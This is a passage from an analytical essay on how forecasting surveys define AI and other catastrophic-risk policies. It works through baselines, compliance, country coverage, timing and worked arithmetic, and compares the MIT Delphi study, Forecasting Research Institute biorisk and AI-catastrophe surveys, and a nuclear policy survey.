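The weights can also depend on why the government adopted the policy. In VanderWeele and Hernán's example, a patient's health plan may affect both whether she has surgery and who performs it, so researchers who ignore the plan can get the effect of surgery wrong. Similarly, a warning incident that leads Congress to pass a licensing law could also make agencies more likely to enforce it. Suppose the first respondent learns that an incident led to the law and changes her weights to 20%, 30% and 50%. That change alone would lower her answer from 8.2% to 6.4%, but she would also have to allow for the incident as a sign that AI is more dangerous than she had thought. So on the observational reading, news of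 adoption can change both the weights and the risk under each version. On the interventional reading, she should use the weights for a law that Congress passes for no special reason.

People can fully comply with a minimum standard in different ways. VanderWeele and Hernán discuss a study of how much heart disease there would be if everybody exercised for at least 30 minutes a day. The study modelled this in two ways. In one, people who had exercised for less than 30 minutes did exactly 30. In the other, each of them did as much as a randomly chosen similar person who already met the standard, which could be well over 30 minutes. A forecaster faces the same choice with an AI safety standard. She may assume that reluctant developers would do the bare minimum, or that they would behave like the careful developers who met the standard before it was law. She will probably expect a lower risk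 in the second case.

### Enacting a rule and obeying it

Enactment, legal force, compliance and enforcement don't always occur together. Developers may obey an unenforced rule because their insurers require it, and a company may keep breaking a rule despite repeated fines from an agency because it finds the fines cheaper than complying.

Medical researchers face a similar gap, because patients don't always take the treatment a trial assigns them. *Guidelines for estimating causal effects in pragmatic randomized trials* (Murray, Swanson and Hernán, 2019) distinguishes two effects. The intention-to-treat effect is the effect of assigning people to a treatment, whether or not they take it. The per-protocol effect is the effect of receiving the treatment as the trial's protocol specifies.

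The two can differ considerably. In a large American trial of hormone therapy after the menopause, the estimated rate of breast cancer was 25% higher among women assigned to the therapy than among those assigned to a placebo. But after six years, only 58% of the therapy group and 62% of the placebo group were still taking their pills. Researchers estimated that the therapy would have raised the rate by 68% if everybody had followed the instructions. A woman who intends to take the therapy as instructed needs the higher figure, while a health service predicting the effect of offering it to many women, some of whom will stop, needs the lower one.

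The lower figure is also harder to apply elsewhere. In a trial that Murray and colleagues describe, about 30% of the people invited to have a colonoscopy declined. That proportion varies between populations, so the effect of an invitation in one country may be a poor guide to its effect in another. The effect of the colonoscopy itself is likely to vary less. Similarly, an estimate for "the United States enacts licensing" wouldn't apply to a country whose regulators are much stronger or weaker, even if licences work equally well wherever developers obey them.

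Researchers disagree about which effect a trial should emphasise. Murray and colleagues recommend reporting both. Ferreira and Tanni (2026), in *Why intention-to-treat matters*, recommend the effect of assignment as the main result, because patients who depart from their assigned treatment often differ from those who don't. In a Brazilian trial of two kinds of breathing support, 117 of 1,766 patients switched, some because they were getting worse. Leaving such patients out could make a treatment look better than it is. Similarly, if only careful developers obey an unenforced AI law, their good safety record doesn't show how the law would affect other developers.

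A forecasting panel has no randomised groups to preserve, so researchers can ask for both figures and use whichever suits the decision. A legislator deciding how to vote, or a funder considering a campaign for the law, should use the effect of enactment, which is a reduction of 1.8 points for the respondent who answered 8.2%. Using the 6-point reduction under full enforcement would overestimate the benefit more than threefold. The full-enforcement figure is useful to an official setting the inspection budget, who can compare it with the 2 points that weak obedience would bring. It also helps a research group decide whether to spend years on inspection methods, because it shows how much licensing could achieve if inspections worked.

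For social programmes, *Strengthening causal inference from randomised controlled trials of complex interventions* similarly distinguishes the effect of offering a programme from its effect under ideal delivery. Delivery depends on how faithfully staff follow the plan, how many people the programme reaches, and how much of it they receive. The counterparts for a licensing law might be whether officials apply the written standard, how many laboratories they inspect, and how often they return. A regulator could do well on one of these and badly on the others, which a word like "enforced" doesn't show.

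"Obey" also needs a definition. Murray and colleagues describe a trial of candesartan, a heart drug, whose protocol allowed patients to stop taking it if they developed kidney problems or low blood pressure. A patient who stopped for either reason was still following the protocol. Likewise, if a licensing law exempts military projects, a military laboratory that trains a model without a licence is complying with the law, so full compliance would leave the risk from those projects unchanged.

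Finally, enactment can change behaviour even if nobody applies the rule. Patients and doctors who know which treatment a trial has assigned may change other habits, so Murray and colleagues warn that assignment can have an effect even when the treatment has none. Similarly, developers might hire safety staff as soon as Congress passes a licensing law, or the public might relax because it believes the government has dealt with the problem. The enforcement example ignores these possibilities by putting the risk at 10% both without the rule and with a rule that no agency applies.

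### Countries

A law affects only the developers it covers, even if they all obey it perfectly. Suppose the total risk of a catastrophe is 10%, 60% of that risk comes from developers the law covers, and the law halves the risk from them. Those developers account for 6 percentage points of the risk, so the law removes 3 points.

reduction = total risk × covered share × proportional cut = 10 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 3 points

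The covered share here is the share of the risk that the policy covers, which can be very different from the share of companies or countries it covers. A law that binds only five developers out of a hundred might cover most of the risk if those five train all the most capable models.

Some covered activity may move to places where the law doesn't apply. If a fifth of it moves and remains as dangerous, the law affects only 4.8 of the original 6 points and the reduction falls to 2.4. Other governments and foreign competitors may react too.

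| What happens elsewhere | Calculation | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 10 × 0.6 × 0.5 | 3 points |
| A fifth of the covered activity moves abroad | 10 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 | 2.4 points |
| Countries with half of the uncovered risk copy the law | 3 + 10 × 0.2 × 0.5 | 4 points |
| Uncovered rivals speed up, and the risk from them rises by a quarter | 3 − 10 × 0.4 × 0.25 | 2 points |
| The law covers the whole world | 10 × 0.5 | 5 points |

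Leakage could do more harm than the table suggests. If the fifth that moved became three times as dangerous, perhaps because the new host country had no safety rules, it would contribute 3.6 points of risk instead of 1.2, which would cancel the whole reduction of 2.4 points. But the risk might fall if the move cut developers off from the computing power and staff they needed.

How much activity leaks depends partly on what makes a developer subject to the law. If the law applies to training on American soil, a company can escape it by building a data centre abroad. If it applies to American companies wherever they train, a company would have to move its legal home to escape. If it applies to any model on sale in the United States, a developer who wants American customers cannot escape by moving, but the law may miss models used only inside a company. The licensing question allows all three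 versions.

Imitation and rivalry are difficult in another way, because they depend on decisions by other governments and companies. VanderWeele and Hernán note that the standard methods of causal inference usually assume "no interference", meaning that one person's outcome doesn't depend on which treatment other people receive. The assumption is reasonable for a blood-pressure pill, but less so for a vaccine, because vaccinated people may protect their neighbours. It fails badly for AI policy, because a catastrophe that begins in one country can kill people in all of them, and governments watch what others do. The effect of an American licensing law therefore depends on what China and Europe have already done and on how they would respond.

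A forecaster can include other countries' possible responses in the weighted average. Suppose licensing in the United States lowers the risk by 3 points if no other country copies it and by 4 points if others do. If she gives imitation a 30% chance and expects no other change, licensing lowers the risk by 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 3 = 3.3 points. But if a question supposes that the United States alone requires licences, it could mean that no other country ever copies the law, or only that no other country has a similar law on the day it passes. She should answer 3 points under the first meaning and 3.3 under the second.

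### Dates

A law can take effect too late to prevent much of the harm. If 40% of the covered risk comes before that date, the law can reduce only the remaining 60%, and the 3-point reduction becomes 1.8 points.

reduction = 10 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.8 points

Congress might pass a law in one year and bring it into force two years later, and an agency might impose the first penalty some years after that. The date that counts as the start depends on when developers change their behaviour. Perhaps 20% of the covered risk arises before the law comes into force and 40% before an agency first enforces it. If developers obey as soon as the law binds them, the reduction is 2.4 points, but if they wait until the first penalty, it is 1.8. Some might prepare before the law comes into force, while others might hurry to finish large training runs before they need a licence, which would raise the risk in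 the meantime.

The share of risk that falls before a law takes effect can be much larger than the share of time. A law that takes effect at the start of 2031 misses four of the 24 years from the start of 2027 to the end of 2050, or a sixth of the period. If dangerous systems arrive in 2028 and developers learn to control them within a few years, those four years could contain 40% or more of the risk, whereas if dangerous systems arrive in 2040, they contain almost none of it. Two forecasters who agree about licences but disagree about the speed of AI progress will therefore give different estimates for the same law.

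Laws can also end. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* discusses mothers who start breastfeeding, some of whom stop before three months and some of whom continue for longer. "Starting" describes both groups, though their babies may gain different amounts of weight. Similarly, "the United States adopts licensing" describes both a law that lasts until 2050 and one that the next Congress repeals. If the law takes effect after 40% of the covered risk has passed and is repealed before the last 20%, it acts on only 40% of that risk, and the reduction is 1.2 points instead of 1.8. With an even chance of such a repeal, the expected reduction is 1.5 points.

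Whether to include the chance of repeal depends on the decision. A legislator who can't prevent a later repeal should include that chance and use the 1.5 points. Someone who wants to know what lasting licensing would achieve should assume no repeal and use the 1.8. Keene, Lynggaard and colleagues (2023), in *Why estimands are needed to define treatment effects in clinical trials*, discuss a similar choice in a trial of the diabetes drug semaglutide. Patients whose blood sugar stayed too high could take an additional "rescue" medicine, and the researchers expected more of them to need it in the placebo group. They could compare the two groups as they turned out, rescue medicine included, or estimate the difference if nobody had taken it. Keene and colleagues conclude that there is no single "true" treatment effect until researchers specify how they handle such events. Emergency AI rules could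 play the same role as the rescue medicine, since a country without licensing may be more likely to need them.

The outcome horizon matters too, because a policy may delay a catastrophe without preventing it. Hernán and Robins give an extreme example, in which two investigators get different but correct results from the same trial of antibiotics among elderly people with plague. One counts deaths within a year and finds that antibiotics reduce them by 95%. The other counts deaths within 100 years, by which time everybody has died, and finds no effect. In an AI example, licensing might lower the risk of a catastrophe by 2050 from 10% to 7%, but the risk by 2100 only from 20% to 19%. A question about the risk by 2050 would show a reduction of 3 percentage points, while one about the risk by 2100 would show a reduction of 1. The delay could still benefit the people who live through those decades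 and give researchers more time to make AI safe, but a probability by 2100 would reflect only the catastrophes that the extra time helps to prevent.

### Combining the factors

Small differences in what forecasters assume can add up. One forecaster supposes that licensing starts today and covers the whole world, so she expects a reduction of 5 points. Another supposes that it covers 60% of the risk, that a fifth of the covered activity moves abroad, and that 40% of the covered risk falls before the law takes effect:

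10 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.44 points

Her estimate is less than a third of the other person's, although both believe that a licence halves the risk from any developer subject to it.

Multiplying the factors assumes that they don't affect one another. But strict enforcement might drive more developers abroad, and a long delay before the law takes effect would give them time to move. The formula also applies the same percentage cut in risk to every covered developer. If the few most dangerous developers are also the best at evading inspectors, a law that nearly everybody obeys could leave most of the risk in place.

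Adding risks from different sources is an approximation too. If covered developers have a 6% chance of causing a catastrophe and the others independently have a 4% chance, the chance that at least one group does so is 1 − 0.94 × 0.96 = 9.76%, slightly less than 10%. The gap grows when the risks are larger. At 60% and 40%, the total would be 76%, and halving the risk from covered developers would lower it to 58%, a reduction of 18 points rather than the 30 given by the simple formula. The reduction is smaller because in some of the futures where the law stops covered developers from causing a catastrophe, the others cause one anyway.

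The formulas also leave out most side effects of the kind Cartwright had in mind. A licensing system might concentrate AI development in a few large companies that can afford the paperwork, which could make development easier to supervise or make those companies too powerful to regulate. Licensing might also slow safety research along with everything else. A forecaster who expects such effects has to adjust her estimate for them separately.

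Describing a policy precisely doesn't guarantee that there is evidence about it. Hernán and Robins give the example of researchers who want to study transplants by surgeons who have done at least ten in the last five years, but whose data only cover surgeons who have done between five and nine. The researchers may reasonably assume that the difference is unimportant, but they couldn't if every surgeon had done only one. Nobody has data on decades of strictly enforced licences for training AI models, so a forecaster has to rely on evidence from weaker AI laws or from licensing in other industries. The quality of her estimate depends on how good her reasons are for thinking that those cases are similar enough to the policy in the question.

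## What published surveys specified and left open

Surveys on how much policies or safety work would change the risk of a catastrophe differ greatly in how much they tell respondents about the measures. In 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asked people who work on long-term AI risk how likely the future was to turn out much worse than it could have because humanity was "not doing enough" technical AI safety research. Respondents can hardly define "enough" except as the amount that would have prevented the loss, so their answers don't show what a particular increase in research would achieve. In 2023 Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute held a workshop to look for specific actions instead. Comparing actions requires saying what each one involves, and even the most recent surveys often leave much of this to the respondent.

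### Two scenarios in the Delphi study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes its policy in one sentence and applies it to 24 kinds of risk. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for a lack of transparency in AI systems. For each risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the global collapse of democracy.

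She did this twice, under two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments "continue their existing practices but do not implement additional AI-specific risk mitigations". In "pragmatic mitigations", they "make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI". These are the average probabilities of a catastrophic outcome for the four risks that fell the most:

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Proportional cut |
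|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | 43% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human goals | about 17% | 9% | about 47% |

Under business as usual, the average was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic mitigations it stayed above 10% for five of them, and no risk fell below 5%.

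The second scenario describes the efforts as "cost-effective", so an expert who accepts that premise almost has to expect them to reduce risk. The researchers found a statistically significant fall in severity for all 24 risks, but this is weak evidence that mitigation works, since the scenario more or less assumes it.

The size of the reductions is more informative but hard to interpret. The researchers offer three possible reasons why the highest risks fell by the most points. Experts may consider those risks easier to reduce, people may already be working on them, or a large risk may have more room to fall. But any mitigations already under way when the experts answered arguably belonged in business as usual and should have lowered that figure instead.

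### Existing practices and scheduled laws

The definition of business as usual that the experts saw is close to a frozen baseline, because it rules out additional measures. But it leaves unclear how to treat a law that has passed but not yet taken effect.

For example, some forecasters in a later survey by the Forecasting Research Institute pointed to powers under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act that would take effect in August 2026. When the Delphi panel answered in autumn 2025, the EU had enacted those powers but they were not yet in force. An expert could reasonably include them in business as usual because no government had to decide anything further, or exclude them because nobody was using them yet and so they were not an existing practice.

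Suppose an expert thinks a risk is 22% without the EU's scheduled powers, 20% with them and 12% with pragmatic mitigations (these figures are invented). She will report that the mitigations reduce the risk by 8 percentage points if she counts the powers as business as usual, and by 10 if she doesn't. Another expert who expected the EU to delay the powers, or not to use them, would get a third answer.

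Companies' existing practices cause a similar difficulty. If a laboratory tests each new model and adds safeguards when the tests show new dangers, continuing this practice means adding mitigations, which the second half of the definition excludes. At least some experts seem to have assumed that defences would improve, but too slowly. In the supplement to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, one comment describes business as usual as a world in which opportunities for attack expand "faster than hardening", and another predicts that AI capabilities will outpace testing and governance. An expert who took the definition literally would have held defences at their 2025 level and probably given a higher risk estimate.

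### Which mitigations the experts imagined

The researchers acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policy packages, and that this adds noise to the comparison between the scenarios. They kept the description brief on purpose, because a more specific one, such as a percentage of GDP spent on mitigation, might have anchored respondents on a number whose practical meaning even experts wouldn't know. They also didn't want to build in assumptions about future policy that the panel might reject. Before the survey, they asked six experts to think aloud while answering, and these testers took "pragmatic mitigations" to mean realistic near-term measures, not the best or worst imaginable.

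The testers therefore roughly agreed on how ambitious the measures were. But the panel's written comments show that equally realistic measures can otherwise have little in common. The published comments are only a selection, so we can't infer from them how common each assumption was.

The policies that respondents had in mind ranged from something close to a compulsory slowdown to changes in app design. An expert on dangerous capabilities assumed controls on computing power, mandatory tests before release and incident reporting. Another, writing about AI systems with goals of their own, expected much of the reduction in risk to come from slowing AI progress and from rules forcing laboratories to adopt basic internal security. An expert on competition between developers imagined a lighter arrangement in which developers would jointly own an insurance company and use it to police one another,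 with small nudges from government. For the loss of human autonomy, one respondent pictured labels showing where content came from, takedowns and screens that offer users a choice of service.

Readings of the scenario also differ on enforcement. An expert on discrimination lowered her probability of severe harm only from 30% to 20%, because companies might apply the measures unevenly, authorities might under-enforce them, and competition might push firms to evade them. She treated weak enforcement as part of the scenario. Someone who read "efforts to address risks" as efforts that succeed would have expected a larger fall.

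A few experts resisted the premise. One, rating false information, saw no realistic chance that states would create the incentives needed, because some governments benefit from falsehoods. She was predicting whether the condition would come true, but the question asked her to suppose that it had. Another expert found the term "cost-effective" in the definition troublesome, arguing that nobody economises on safety in nuclear power and that AI needs the same approach. On that view, the scenario excludes the measures that would work best, so a small estimated reduction in risk is little guide to what a determined government could do.

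For example, suppose every expert on a panel agrees that voluntary measures would leave the risk from dangerous capabilities at 17% and that strict, enforced rules would leave it at 7%. If half of them answer with voluntary measures in mind and half with strict rules in mind, the study reports the average, 12%, even though nobody on the panel believes that any actual package would produce that level of risk.

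The differences between the measures experts imagined may also be more serious than "noise" suggests. Random differences would tend to cancel out if experts varied around a standard package, but the definition doesn't supply one, and the differences may not be random. Experts who are pessimistic about AI may also be pessimistic about governments, and so imagine weaker measures. Their high risk estimates for the mitigated world would then partly reflect their views of government. The mix of measures may also change from one risk to the next, since different experts rated different risks and thought of different measures for each. The results therefore don't show that a single set of policies takes 10 points off one risk and 8 off another.

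Revising answers in later rounds can clear up a misunderstanding if the survey contains a definition that respondents can check. For the mitigations, the experts could learn what others had assumed but not which assumption was correct.

In their comments, experts also disagreed about what counts as harm. Several put the catastrophic level of financial loss at $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over five years. One argued that AI-assisted cyberattacks already cost more than that, so mitigation could at best help people recover. An expert who thinks of a catastrophe as a single future disaster would rate mitigation as far more effective. Another respondent asked whether "harm" was absolute or relative to a world without AI, citing a statistical estimate of kidney function that leads some patients to miss out on transplants. If the alternative is an expensive test that the same patients couldn't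 get, it is unclear how many of the resulting deaths count as harm from the estimate. The survey specified a baseline without a policy but not one without AI.

The researchers handled one such confusion more strictly. One of the 24 risks was "AI welfare and rights", the treatment of AI systems that might be able to suffer. None of the rating scale's ten areas of harm covered AI systems, so the instructions told experts to adapt the column for human and civil rights. The experts found this difficult. One thought the risk was almost certainly nothing, but that in the unlikely case that AI systems can suffer, the harm could be many orders of magnitude worse than factory farming. Another mainly expected harm to people, from bad decisions based on the mistaken belief that AI systems have feelings. Because respondents disagreed about whose harm they were rating, the researchers left the item out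 of the main charts and warned readers not to conclude from its low scores that it is unimportant. The comments on mitigations show a similar split, with some experts rating voluntary measures and others compulsory ones, but the study still reports those results among its main findings.

### Safeguards against an engineered epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a July 2025 memo, describes a survey with much more definite conditions. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the probability that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert forecast was 0.3% at baseline, 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus, and 0.4% if governments and companies also introduced a set of safeguards.

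The summaries describe the safeguards differently. The key findings at the top of the memo mention two, and a later passage adds a third, along with the countries involved. The abstract of the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, gives an even shorter description.

| Description | Rules for AI models | Screening by companies that make DNA to order |
|---|---|---|
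| Memo, key findings | Companies implement measures against jailbreaking | A legal requirement; no countries named |
| Memo, later passage | Frontier models must be proprietary, with closed weights, and have safeguards against jailbreaking | Required by major economies |
| Abstract of the study | "LLM safeguards" | "Mandatory"; no countries named |

Jailbreaking a model means tricking it into giving help its developer meant it to refuse. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who can download them can run the model on their own computers and remove its safeguards. A company's measures against jailbreaking therefore do little about a model with open weights. Someone who reads only the key findings might apply the 0.4% to a world where leading companies protect their own chatbots but equally capable models are free to download. The longer description excludes that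 world, and most of the political controversy about such a rule would probably concern the part the short description omits.

"Major economies" matters for a similar reason, because a buyer turned away by an American supplier can try one in a country without the rule. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* reports that many suppliers screen voluntarily and that regulations differ between countries. The 0.4% figure assumes international screening and a ban on open frontier models, so an American senator who used it to argue for a national screening law would be crediting that law with the effect of both measures.

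The institute's post *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* contains the same short and long descriptions. Writers have to shorten a condition to fit a headline, and the short version is accurate but incomplete. Readers often remember the number and the short description, which together make the policy seem less demanding than the one the panel considered.

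Even the long description only partly specifies how far the rules have taken effect. In it, developers have "instituted" safeguards against jailbreaking, which suggests that the safeguards are working, but governments have "required" closed weights and screening, which could just mean that a law exists.

The survey also needs a careful choice of baseline. The safeguards should not be compared with 0.3%, because on that comparison they seem to raise the risk. They belong in a world where AI has already made the virus easier to produce, and there they cut the risk from 1.25% to 0.4%, which removes about nine-tenths of the increase. But the 1.25% doesn't assume that safeguards are absent. Suppose an expert with exactly these views thinks that, if AI became this capable, there would be a 20% chance of the full set of safeguards anyway. Her risk without the full set is then

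(1.25% − 0.2 × 0.4%) / 0.8 ≈ 1.46%

and the full set lowers it by 1.06 points, compared with the 0.85 points she seems to report.

Medians create another difficulty. The 1.25% and the 0.4% may come from different people, so the gap between them needn't be the reduction that the median expert expects. Take three experts:

| Expert | Without the stated safeguards | With them | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
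| First | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.1 points |
| Second | 1.25% | 0.2% | 1.05 points |
| Third | 3% | 2.9% | 0.1 points |
| Median | 1.25% | 0.4% | 0.1 points |

The medians match the published ones and differ by 0.85 points, but two of the three experts think the safeguards do almost nothing. The real panel may well have agreed more than these three do. A researcher can check by calculating each expert's reduction and taking the median of those reductions. Averages don't have this problem if the same people answer both questions, so the Delphi study's average reductions do describe its panel.

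The baseline also went out of date quickly. The experts gave a risk of 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving, and most respondents thought this wouldn't happen until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and its partner SecureBio then found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025. An expert who stood by her conditional forecast should then have stopped using 0.3% as her baseline. But in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the institute reports that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates for 2028 after seeing a randomised trial, from mid-2025, of how much AI helps people with laboratory work. Anyone who quotes the effect of the safeguards today has to choose which baseline to measure it from.

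### Six policies against nuclear war

The 2024 nuclear study by Williams and colleagues is useful for comparison because it defines several policies separately. In its first survey, 110 experts and 41 skilled forecasters estimated the probability of a nuclear catastrophe causing at least 10 million deaths before 2045. The median expert said 5% and the median forecaster 1%. A month later, nearly all the participants estimated how six policies would change that probability.

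The median expert thought a crisis communications network would cut the risk by 25%, the largest reduction for any of the six policies. The network would connect the leaders of all nuclear-armed states over lines that withstand physical damage and cyberattacks. A "failsafe review" came second, at 20%. Under this policy, all nuclear-armed states would set up a process to identify the risks of accidental or inadvertent use and plan how to reduce them. The median expert thought all six policies together would halve the risk, and the median forecaster expected a cut of 42%.

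These descriptions specify which countries take part, and the researchers rule out a treaty that nobody carries out by asking about implementation. But a failsafe review only obliges a state to identify risks and make plans, so a state could complete the review without ever acting on the plans, and the policy as described would still exist.

Participants compared each policy with their own starting forecast, which is the expected-path baseline. Because the researchers also asked how likely each policy was, a reader can estimate the reduction from non-adoption. The median expert gave the crisis network a 15% chance. If one person held all the median views, her risk with the network would be 3.75%, and without it

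(5% − 0.15 × 3.75%) / 0.85 ≈ 5.22%

The network would then lower the risk by 1.47 points, compared with 1.25 points when measured from the expected path. The correction is approximate because the 15% covers only a decision within three years, and states might adopt the network later.

A funder could use the same figures to decide which policy to support. According to the median expert, $500 million would raise the network's chance of adoption from 15% to 25% and the failsafe review's from 15% to 30%. The network would reduce risk more if states adopted it, but the money would reduce risk more if spent on the review, by about 0.18 percentage points compared with 0.15 for the network. By the forecasters' median estimates, the money would reduce risk more if spent on the network, because it would raise the review's chance of adoption only from 7% to 10%. So a funder's choice could depend on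 which group she trusts about the chances of adoption, even if both groups agreed about which policy works better.

The forecast for all six policies together is a check on combining separate forecasts. If the two favourite policies worked independently, they would together cut the risk by 40%, since 0.75 × 0.8 = 60% would remain. The experts forecast a cut of only 50% from all six. Either they thought the other four policies added little, or they expected the policies to overlap, as two ways of preventing the same accident would. A researcher who asked about each policy alone and combined the answers could easily overstate their joint effect.

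If every nuclear-armed state joined a common network, their relations would probably have improved already, and war would be less likely even if the network never carried a call. Some of the 25% may therefore reflect better relations rather than the network's effect. Williams and colleagues describe their figures as the change in probability "conditional on policy implementation", which fits both the observational and the interventional reading.

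The limitations listed in their summary include a small sample, few participants from East Asia, Eastern Europe and the Middle East, and a choice of policies that may not represent the full range of views. The regional gap matters for a policy that needs every nuclear-armed state to take part, because experts in Washington may misjudge what China or Russia would do with a crisis line. The median participant reported spending nine hours on the two surveys and wrote about 4,200 words of explanation, so hurried reading is unlikely to explain much of the disagreement.

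### Policy responses inside a risk forecast

A forecast can depend heavily on policy even if the question doesn't mention any. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its regular panel on AI for the probability of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity. Respondents gave one answer for a scenario of slow progress, in which AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and another for a scenario of rapid progress, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030.

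| Median expert | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In their written explanations, respondents agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves policymakers and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and prompt governments to impose protective rules in time.

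These respondents used the expected-path baseline, and their low forecasts rely on governments acting. Suppose one of them, in the rapid scenario, sees a 60% chance that a warning event leads to strict rules. She puts the risk by 2050 at 2% with those rules and 9.5% otherwise, so she answers 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 9.5% = 5%. A colleague who thinks the risk is 5% with or without the rules gives the same answer, though the two disagree about whether strict rules reduce the risk.

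The panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause a warning event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert also gave even odds that such an event, if it happened, would happen by 2035, which implies roughly a 30% chance by that date. The panel thought the United States, the UK or the EU was as likely as not to restrict the release of an AI system by 2030. A forecaster who expects all this has already included a good deal of regulation in her estimate.

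As a result, people can easily misuse the figures in a debate. An opponent of regulation could cite a low forecast as evidence that new rules are unnecessary, even though the forecaster gave a low number because she expected those rules. If legislators rejected the rules because of the forecast, it would no longer apply.

The effect of a slowdown on risk can also depend on its cause, which the panel's slow scenario doesn't specify. The median risk by 2050 is 5% with rapid progress and 1% with slow progress, but a law that slowed AI development would not necessarily lower the risk by those 4 points. If progress is slow because the technology is harder to build than people thought, it is slow everywhere. If it is slow because one country restrains its developers, rivals may continue, and the techniques for building dangerous systems may be ready for anyone who ignores the law. Respondents may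 mostly have had technical obstacles in mind. A question about a slowdown would have to specify who slows down and how.

### The surveys compared

The table shows what the published descriptions of each survey specify. For the nuclear study, it covers the two policies that experts favoured most.

| Survey | Baseline | Legal status | Compliance | Countries | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | Frozen: no additional AI-specific measures | Open: "efforts" may be voluntary or compulsory | Open | "Governments", none named | No start date; harm by September 2030 |
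| Forecasting Research Institute, biorisk | AI lets half of non-experts synthesise influenza; other responses open | Closed weights and DNA screening required; jailbreaking safeguards in place | Open for the legal requirements | Major economies for screening; open for AI models | No start date for safeguards; epidemic in 2028 |
| Williams and colleagues | Expected path: each participant's own forecast | Implemented | States take part, but need not carry out plans from a failsafe review | All nuclear-armed states | Decision within three years for adoption forecasts; catastrophe before 2045 |
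| Forecasting Research Institute, AI catastrophe | Expected path within each progress scenario | No policy stated | No policy stated | No policy stated; harm counted worldwide | Progress by 2030; catastrophe by 2030, 2050 or 2100 |

The first three surveys produced reductions of similar size. Pragmatic mitigations cut the catastrophic risk from dangerous capabilities by 44%, the biological safeguards cut the median risk of an epidemic by 68%, and the six nuclear policies halved the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. But these reductions are measured from different baselines, so together they don't show that experts expect good policy to remove about half of a catastrophic risk. The first uses a frozen baseline, the second a world in which AI has already raised the risk about fourfold, and the third the expected path. The nuclear experts' percentage would probably have been larger with a frozen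 baseline, which would have excluded any other measures they expected governments to take.

Respondents may also prefer round and moderate numbers. In the Delphi study, an expert on overreliance on AI noticed that the panel's answers had moved by about 5 percentage points between the scenarios, and wondered how much of this came from a habit of choosing round figures. If people with no firm view tend to answer "about half" or "5 points lower", similar results across surveys are weaker evidence than they seem.

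Comparisons within a single survey are safer. The nuclear experts judged the crisis network and the failsafe review from the same starting forecast, so their view that the network would reduce risk more is informative even if both percentages are too high. The biorisk panel can support the claim that a particular combination of closed models, safeguards and international screening would offset most of the danger from one AI capability, but not a claim about any one of these measures unless the experts rated it separately. The Delphi panel's most useful finding is that experts who could imagine any realistic measures they liked still gave each of the 24 risks an average chance of catastrophe of at least 5%. This suggests that they don't expect ordinary policy to be enough.

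None of these results gives an estimate for the licensing question. Some experts might have counted licences as "pragmatic mitigations" while others did not, and the biological safeguards would restrict how companies release models without requiring permission to train them. A legislator could use the surveys to decide which risks deserve attention and which kinds of measures to study further. To estimate what her bill would do, she would need to ask a panel about the bill itself and specify the alternative to compare it with.

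We also can't tell from the surveys how much of the disagreement between experts comes from the wording. Every expert in the Delphi study who rated a risk saw the same two short definitions. To measure the effect of the missing details, the researchers would have had to give a random subset of the experts a version that specified whether the mitigations were compulsory and enforced, and compare their answers with the rest.

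## What experiments show about people answering different questions

No published experiment seems to have randomly varied the details of an AI policy condition. Researchers have run similar experiments on other subjects, including housing, climate change and health. Participants often answered a different question from the one the researchers intended, and many didn't notice.

### Ordinary words in household surveys

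In 1992 the survey methodologist Floyd Fowler examined seven questions based on ones in national health surveys and found at least one poorly defined term in each. Versions that defined the terms produced significantly different estimates. The differences show that the definitions mattered, but not how many people had misread the original questions.

Conrad and Schober measured misreading directly in *How Interviewers' Conversational Flexibility Affects the Accuracy of Survey Data*. Respondents answered from invented facts, such as floor plans and shopping receipts, so the researchers knew the correct answer to each question under the official definitions. In 43 telephone interviews, 22 Census Bureau interviewers asked 12 questions from government surveys. Half of the interviewers, chosen at random, could only repeat a question or probe neutrally. The others could also explain what the terms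 in a question meant.

One question was how many half bathrooms a house had. Officially, a half bathroom needs two fixtures, such as a toilet and a sink. Some respondents had a floor plan with an obvious half bathroom, while others had a floor plan where one room had only a single fixture, so they had to decide whether it counted.

| Share of correct answers | Simple cases | Complicated cases |
|---|---|---|
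| Interviewer could not explain terms | 97% | 28% |
| Interviewer could explain terms | 98% | 87% |

The government had tested all 12 questions before using them. They worked almost perfectly when the facts were simple, which may be why nobody had fixed them.

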